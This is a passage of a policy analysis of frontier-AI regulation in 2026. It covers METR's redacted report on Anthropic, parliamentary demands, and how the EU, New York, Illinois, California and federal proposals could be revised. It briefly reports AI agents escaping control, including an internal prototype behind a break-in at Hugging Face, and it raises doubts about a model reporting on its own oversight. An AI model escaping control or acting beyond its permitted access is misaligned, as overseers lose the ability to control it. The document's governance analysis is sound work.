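In September the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to give evidence on AI security. One question the committee suggested, in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), was whether safety testing before release should be mandatory. On November 27 its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for METR's full report by December 4. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*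 that if Anthropic did not provide it, Byrne wanted the company to justify each redaction.

Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, gave one general reason for all the redactions: the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, had conceded much the same when the report came out.

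Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He accepted that there was a case for keeping the material from the public, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

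Byrne's distinction is sound, since White's letter gives reasons for keeping the evidence from rivals but not from legislators. Anthropic had already shown it to METR on similar terms. But a company's lawyers would have reason to doubt that a committee of politicians could keep it secret. In November 2018 another Commons committee used its powers to obtain internal Facebook documents from an American businessman visiting London. A California court had sealed the documents, and the committee published about 250 pages of them the next month. The episode also shows that a committee needs unusual circumstances to force disclosure. It can order a company to produce papers, but it has little practical means of enforcing the order if the company is based abroad.

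### What a law could have added, and at what cost

A regulator with a duty of secrecy would have been a more suitable recipient than a parliamentary committee. If the law had required Anthropic to file the complete report with such a regulator, officials could have checked whether METR described the missing evidence fairly and asked other experts to examine the analysis of bottlenecks. SB 53 does not require developers to hand over an outside evaluator's work, and its confidential summaries cover only catastrophic risk, which does not include faster research in itself.

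A law could also set a stricter test for redactions than SB 53 does. It might require the company to show that a passage would reveal something a competitor could use, and to offer a less precise version whenever possible. For example, if a passage disclosed that a new technique had made one stage of training four times as efficient, the company could leave out the technique and the stage but still report that efficiency data supported a speedup of more than 1.5 times. Someone outside the company would have to judge the redactions. METR negotiated the right to disclose redactions but not to overrule them.

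The greatest benefit might be that every large developer would have to take part. Anthropic chose to let METR in, but in the same period it declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. Google DeepMind claimed in October that its progress had not significantly accelerated, and no outside evaluator has published a comparable check of that claim. Commenting on METR's access, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well (EconoTimes). Nobody can repeat METR's analysis without data that only Anthropic can provide.

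However, a legal duty might have produced a worse investigation. Anthropic gave METR forecasts of an unreleased model's performance and the dates when staff first used each model. A legislature writing a list of required documents would probably not have thought to include either. A company complying with that list would tend to hand over only what was on it, after its lawyers had read it. Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected.

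Interviews could suffer more than documents. The researcher who credited hiring, and the staff who voted on their own productivity with emoji, were speaking loosely to people they had some reason to trust. They might have been more careful if a government agency kept the notes. OpenAI's dismissal of a researcher who had dealt with METR gave people in the industry another reason for caution. In an earlier proposal on what companies should disclose, METR acknowledged that disclosure requirements could encourage developers to avoid discovering risks. PulseAugur summarises METR's answer as different levels of disclosure for the public, governments and outside researchers.

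METR published one week after its access ended. An official review of each redaction, with a chance for the company to appeal, could easily take three months. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old speed, it would make what used to be six months of progress in that time, and the findings would describe models that its staff had stopped using. The evaluator could avoid this delay by publishing the redacted version immediately and leaving the dispute over the rest for afterwards.

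A duty to file the full report would therefore do the least damage if it excluded METR's interview notes and applied after publication. But if it covered only companies that had invited evaluators in, a developer could avoid filing by not inviting any. To prevent this, lawmakers would also have to make audits mandatory, and compulsion would then replace some of the goodwill that METR's access depended on.

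## Laws designed to be revised: the European Union, New York, Illinois and federal proposals

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research, up from less than 1% in February. Suppose officials who read this had wanted every large developer to report each quarter the share of its AI research that AI leads and the share of AI agents' work that people check. No law then in force required either figure. How soon officials could have added these requirements depends on who may change a law's details.

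The table lists the enacted laws' arrangements for revision. The speeds are estimates based on the legal steps in each procedure and on how long similar changes have taken.

| Law | Who can change the details | Likely speed | Main check | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, for the compute threshold and the contents of technical documentation | Nine months to a year | The European Parliament or the member states' Council can block a change | Threshold still at 10^25 operations |
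| EU code of practice | The Commission's AI Office, working with outside experts and companies | Up to nine months | Companies can refuse to sign | First two-year review due in 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | The Department of Technology recommends new definitions and the Legislature decides | A year or more | A vote in both houses and the governor's signature | First recommendations due by January 1, 2027 |
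| New York's RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services, by regulation | Six months to a year | Public comment and the courts | Law takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | An emergency management agency recommends changes and the General Assembly decides | Most of a year | A vote in both houses and the governor's signature | First recommendations due by January 1, 2029 |

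### Europe's general duties and detailed code

The AI Act states its duties broadly. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Their tests must reflect "the state of the art", so in principle the duty becomes more demanding whenever researchers devise a better test, though a company and the Commission could argue for months about which tests the phrase covers.

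Companies that sign the safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promise to write a safety framework, review it at least once a year and send the AI Office a report on each model. They update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories also estimate when they will build a model that reaches a higher tier of risk than any they have now, a forecast that few other rules for AI developers require.

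Signing the code is optional. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that does not sign has to convince the Commission that it meets the Act's requirements in another adequate way. Companies could also decline to sign a revised code, so the AI Office has to keep any revision acceptable to them.

The code already lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities companies should consider when they look for risks, but it doesn't require companies to report a number. To get the two figures from every signatory, the AI Office would have to reopen the text. The first version took a little over nine months, from an opening meeting in September 2024 to publication in July 2025, and about a thousand people took part. A narrow amendment should be quicker. The Commission has said it will review the code at least every two years, which is a long time for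 a measure that can change a lot in six months.

The Commission could instead amend the annex that lists the contents of a model's technical documentation. It would consult national experts and the public, and Parliament and the Council would then have three months to object, or six if either extended the period. The Commission can use the same procedure to change the compute threshold or add other indicators. An amended annex would bind even companies that never signed the code. However, the annex concerns individual models, while the share of research led by AI describes a whole company, so a developer could argue that adding it exceeded the Commission's power to keep the list up to date.

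The fastest route requires no rule change. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after the agent escapes, and it could put the two questions to every large developer within weeks in the same way, provided it needed the answers to judge compliance. But each company would count in its own way, the public probably wouldn't see the answers, and the Commission would have to ask again every quarter.

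### California's yearly review

California's mechanism is the weakest in the table. From 2027 the Department of Technology must assess each year whether SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer still fit the technology. It has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. These sensible questions all concern which companies the law applies to. The review doesn't cover what those companies report, which is the subject of the two figures.

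A lawmaker would need a bill, and the 2026 session ended in August. A bill introduced in the next session could pass by September 2027 and take effect on January 1, 2028, more than 15 months after Anthropic published its figures. A two-thirds vote could bring it into force sooner. Anthropic's preferred measures had partly changed within eleven weeks, so a bill drafted in January might be out of date by the time the governor signed it.

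### New York's rulemaking office

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had agreed on amendments with the legislature and signed them on March 27, 2026. The amendments replaced most of the act's text with wording close to that of California's law and added a regulator that can write rules.

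The new text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), puts an office within the Department of Financial Services in charge of the law. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 72 hours of determining that it occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it did. California allows 15 days. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement, renew it every two years and share the cost of running the office.

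Some small differences in wording could matter. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a company "handles" each topic, while California requires it to describe how the company "approaches" the topic. New York's office may also pass companies' summaries of internal use to other parts of government, which SB 53 doesn't expressly allow. From 2028, the office can use its yearly report to recommend changes to any part of the law, not just the definitions.

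The office may adopt rules to implement the law and "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. It could use this power to require the two figures, for example as set items in the quarterly summaries. Its parent department's cybersecurity regulation for banks and insurers, which also has a 72-hour reporting deadline, took about six months from proposal to taking effect in March 2017. A major amendment took about a year, from November 2022 to November 2023. At that pace, a rule proposed in January 2027 would be final between summer 2027 and early 2028.

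"May consider" is an odd phrase for a grant of power, and a developer could use it to challenge the office's rules. New York's highest court struck down a state agency's indoor smoking rules in 1987 and New York City's limit on large sugary drinks in 2014. In both cases it held that unelected officials had made policy choices that belonged to legislators. A developer could make the same argument against a duty to reveal how it does its research. The office would have a stronger defense than the health officials did, because the legislature specifically mentioned extra reporting. But the clause's examples are modest, such as providing information after an incident and sending frameworks to the office.

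### Illinois's auditors

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law built on the same core template. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that it goes further than the other two by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year.

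Under the engrossed bill, which the state Senate sent to the House, the audits begin in 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, though the developer may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to work on its premises. The auditor then reports any material departures from the requirements and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

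Audit methods can improve without an amendment to the law, because auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which will presumably change as the profession learns how to audit AI companies. But auditors check whether a company has complied with the law and its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough. For example, they could check whether a company tracks how much of its research is led by AI only if the company had committed to this in its framework.

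As engrossed, SB 315 has no general clause that lets the state's emergency management agency create new reporting duties. The agency would instead make recommendations in a yearly report starting in 2029. A related bill, SB 3312, also titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), would have required the state's technology department to review definitions and standards and recommend updates. Legislators could act on their own to get the two figures earlier, and a bill passed in spring 2027 might take effect that summer.

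As a shortcut, the agency might also try adding questions about AI research to the disclosure statement that large developers must file every year. The bill says the statement must contain "all the information required by the Agency", which could be read broadly enough to allow this. But the bill then lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a court would probably conclude that legislators meant a registration form. New York's disclosure statement requirement has nearly the same wording.

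New York could therefore require the two figures, but its law provides no yearly audit to check them. Illinois will have auditors but can't easily require the figures. Most large developers will fall under both laws, but an Illinois auditor doesn't have to check what a company files in New York.

### Federal proposals

OpenAI was the first to publish a plan in the summer of 2026. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would turn the provisions shared by the three state laws into a federal law and strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, but couldn't block a release. The plan appeared the day after a White House executive order on frontier AI, in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders, according to Khan's (2026) close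 reading for the Institute for Security and Technology, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

OpenAI acknowledges in the blueprint that policymakers have no reliable way to measure recursive self-improvement. CAISI would develop measures with companies and academics, developers would share "appropriate" measurements, and certified assessors would periodically check them. The two figures could be added to this system as soon as CAISI had a method, without a new law or regulation. The trade-off for this flexibility is a loose duty, since OpenAI doesn't specify how often companies would share their measurements or who would decide which ones are appropriate.

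OpenAI's proposal on incident reporting became outdated within weeks. On June 2 it proposed that companies report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". But an internal prototype was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in in July, and by August OpenAI wanted California's law to cover models still in training. If Congress had enacted the June text at once, the law would have needed amending by midsummer.

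*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August by Americans for Responsible Innovation, has the most detailed plan for reporting on AI research. It adapts the reports that public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Each developer would file confidential figures every quarter, plus a report within four business days of discovering a material change. Congress would fix four broad categories of disclosure in the statute, and a regulator would set the subcategories, measurement rules and deadlines.

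This plan would not need to be amended to require the two figures, because it includes similar ones from the start. Developers would report the share of their computing power that goes to autonomous work in each category, and the share of the output that people examine. ARI prefers measures that an auditor can check, and treats companies' own estimates as supplements. Anthropic's 26%, which is based on a Claude model's grading of tasks, would probably count as an estimate. Computing power is harder to misreport, but it can also mislead, because an agent that spends a week of computing on a trivial search raises the share as much as one that spends it designing an important experiment.

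ARI would also ask whether human oversight is meaningful, for instance whether supervisors get AI output slowly enough to assess it. The public would see summaries of only the safety, evaluation and oversight category. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that ARI returned to the subject in October with a proposal to make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

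The plan's weakness is that it covers only companies that have both trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. In May, ARI had proposed a test that a company could meet through spending or revenue alone. A regulator would have to review the August plan's compute threshold at fixed intervals, but until the first review an efficient company could stay below the threshold and file nothing.

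In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the draft would let the Secretary of Commerce write rules that set minimum quality standards and update key definitions. Large developers would hire private verification organisations, licensed by CAISI, to judge whether their safety frameworks are good enough. Trahan's office argues that these organisations are "inherently more agile" than a federal regulator.

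Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives. *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, from Trahan's office, presents the bill as part of the same framework. An Under Secretary of Commerce would issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and review them at least once a year. Developers would also have to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt, which removes a condition that excluded the summer's escapes from the state laws.

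The Under Secretary could also change which companies the law covers, but only by raising the thresholds. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, but only Congress could lower it to cover the frontier models that now fall below it.

The two figures could reach officials in two ways under the FRONTIER Act. The Under Secretary could require every framework to describe how the company tracks AI's role in its research, and might be able to add the figures to the form for the quarterly summaries. A licensed verifier could act sooner by asking for the figures at its next visit, since it would have access to all the information it reasonably needs to assess catastrophic risk, including from internal use. It would report at least every six months. The Under Secretary would have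 to revoke a verifier's licence if technology made its methods obsolete, so verifiers would have a strong reason to keep them current. But only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a verifier.

Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford introduced a transparency bill on September 24. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026). The power to enforce a list of disclosures doesn't include the power to extend it, so Congress would have to pass another law to add the two figures unless the senators also let the commission write rules. H.R. 8094, a House bill from March, would give the commission that power by having it set the disclosure requirements with other agencies,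 according to *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

### Overriding state laws

A federal law can override, or preempt, state laws on the same subject. OpenAI wants Congress to preempt state laws on frontier safety once a federal framework exists. The draft Great American AI Act would preempt state laws on AI model development for three years and write the main duties from California, New York and Illinois into federal law. State attorneys general could still enforce those duties. The draft's supporters want to spare companies "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", as Representative Erin Houchin put it in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026).

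A federal law that overrides state laws could spread one mistake nationwide. If Congress had copied SB 53 in late 2025 and overridden the states, the law's definition of an incident, which did not cover the escapes of 2026, would have applied across the country. California could not have widened the definition and New York's office could not have added its own reporting duties, so any fix would have had to come from Congress.

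States can also spread a mistake by copying one another, though. New York and Illinois took the 10^26 threshold and the incident definition from California, so three legislatures now have to correct what a single federal agency could correct once. Preemption is therefore much less risky if the federal law has a working way to be revised. The FRONTIER Act would provide one for the contents of frameworks, but not for a compute threshold that has become too high.

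Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would excuse a company that meets a federal duty from the matching state duty only if the federal one covers the same conduct and protects people at least as well. For example, a federal 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would satisfy California's 15-day rule, but a federal 15-day deadline would not satisfy New York's. States could keep adding duties, including the two figures. They could therefore still correct federal errors, but companies would lose some of the uniformity they want. ARI and other groups asked Senate leaders in September for a federal floor of this kind (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

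An expiry date can also force a revision, but the proposals differ in what expires. In the draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the override of state laws expires after three years, so the states get their powers back if Congress does nothing. That would give companies that dislike state laws a reason to press for an updated federal one. In ARI's plan, the entire system expires after nine years unless Congress renews it. If Congress were deadlocked, companies would lose their federal duties, so opponents of regulation would only have to wait for the expiry date.

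Legislators also bargain over preemption. The Institute for Law & AI, which argued for improving the draft, says Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan faced significant pushback for agreeing. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a separate Senate draft that would also override state AI laws but offers more in return, including a duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models.

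### Whether agencies can do the job

A power to revise rules is useful only if the agency's staff know what to revise. They have to judge, for example, whether the share of research led by AI is a better measure than the share of computing power used by agents, and most of the people best able to judge that work for the AI companies. CAISI has an annual appropriation of $15 million, which the Great American AI Act draft would raise to $100 million. New York's office is in a department whose expertise is in banks and insurers, and Illinois gave the role to an emergency management agency.

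OpenAI suggests giving CAISI new tasks one at a time, along with the staff to carry them out. It would also let companies release a model if CAISI missed its deadline for evaluating it, so an underfunded CAISI would check very little without delaying any releases. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, requires several sets of rules within 180 days. With so little time, an agency would probably borrow from the companies' existing frameworks.

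An industry can come to control its regulator through that borrowing or through money. New York's office will bill large developers for its costs, though they can't choose how much to pay. A private verifier is more exposed to this influence, because under the FRONTIER Act a developer picks and pays its own verifier. ARI would send the fees through a fund run by the regulator, cap how much of a verifier's revenue can come from one developer, and eventually have the government assign a second verifier. These are good precautions, but any verifier will still depend heavily on a few developers because there are only a handful to serve.

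An agency can also require more than the law allows. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to federal agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws, so a company that challenges a new reporting duty has a better chance of winning than before. Legislators can reduce the risk of losing such a challenge by naming in the law the subject an agency can ask about. A clause that let an agency "require information on the use of AI in AI research, and decide how to measure it" would be much safer in court than New York's "may consider".

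Political control also matters because whoever can add a duty can usually remove it. To prevent this, ARI would fix its risk areas in statute and forbid the regulator to lower safety margins from one cycle to the next. The regulator could still relax a technical standard if advances in safety allowed it. In a dispute, however, keeping an old requirement would always be easier than proving it was safe to drop, so the ban on lowering safety margins could preserve some of the useless duties that revision was supposed to remove.

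### Vague duties and the cost of changing them

Broad duties are hard to enforce because a company accused of ignoring "the state of the art" can reply that experts disagree, much as OpenAI defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex by calling its own framework ambiguous. Agency rules can supply the missing detail, such as a figure that companies must report, and a prosecutor can easily prove that a company left that figure blank. This is the best argument for combining a broad statute with a power to write rules.

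Frequent revision also costs developers money. If the agency changed a quarterly form every quarter, and each change took a developer 500 hours of staff time at $200 an hour, the developer would spend $400,000 a year on the changes. That is 0.08% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year. Large developers can afford this, but a startup with a few dozen employees would struggle.

The damage to the data could be more serious. If the agency replaces a measure every year, nobody can tell whether AI's share of research has risen or the definition has changed. The Foundation Model Transparency Index had this problem in 2025. An agency could ask companies to report the old and new measures side by side for two or three quarters, which costs more but keeps the trend readable. Under the FRONTIER Act, changes to the coverage thresholds would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.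 This would give companies time to prepare, but a fast-moving measure could become outdated in the meantime.

Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier argue in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026) that AI will make much of compliance cheaper. Compliance is largely office work, such as collecting records, running tests, watching for incidents and drafting reports, and more capable AI systems can do more of it at a lower price. The cost of regulating AI would then fall as the risks grew, which weakens the usual argument for waiting. They accept that regulation would still have other costs.

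In the example, if AI did 80% of the work on each new form, the yearly cost would drop from $400,000 to $80,000. Anthropic has already done something similar voluntarily, using Claude to compile its index of research automation. If an official wanted a different breakdown, the company could perhaps produce it in days. Illinois's engrossed bill would help agencies review the results, because it requires risk summaries in a machine-readable format that their software could compare.

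Automation does less to reduce a developer's legal costs and risks. A lawyer will still want to read a report that could lead to a penalty or a lawsuit, and disclosing a trade secret will still help rivals. Also, if a developer's model prepares the figures on how well people supervise that model, a regulator has good reason to want a sample of them prepared by hand.

O'Keefe and Frazier also propose that some rules take effect only when AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. A legislature could pass such a rule early while delaying its costs, which would protect startups that can't yet afford to comply. But someone would have to decide when AI had become good enough. The companies know most about that, and any company that disliked the rule would have a reason to understate what its models can do.
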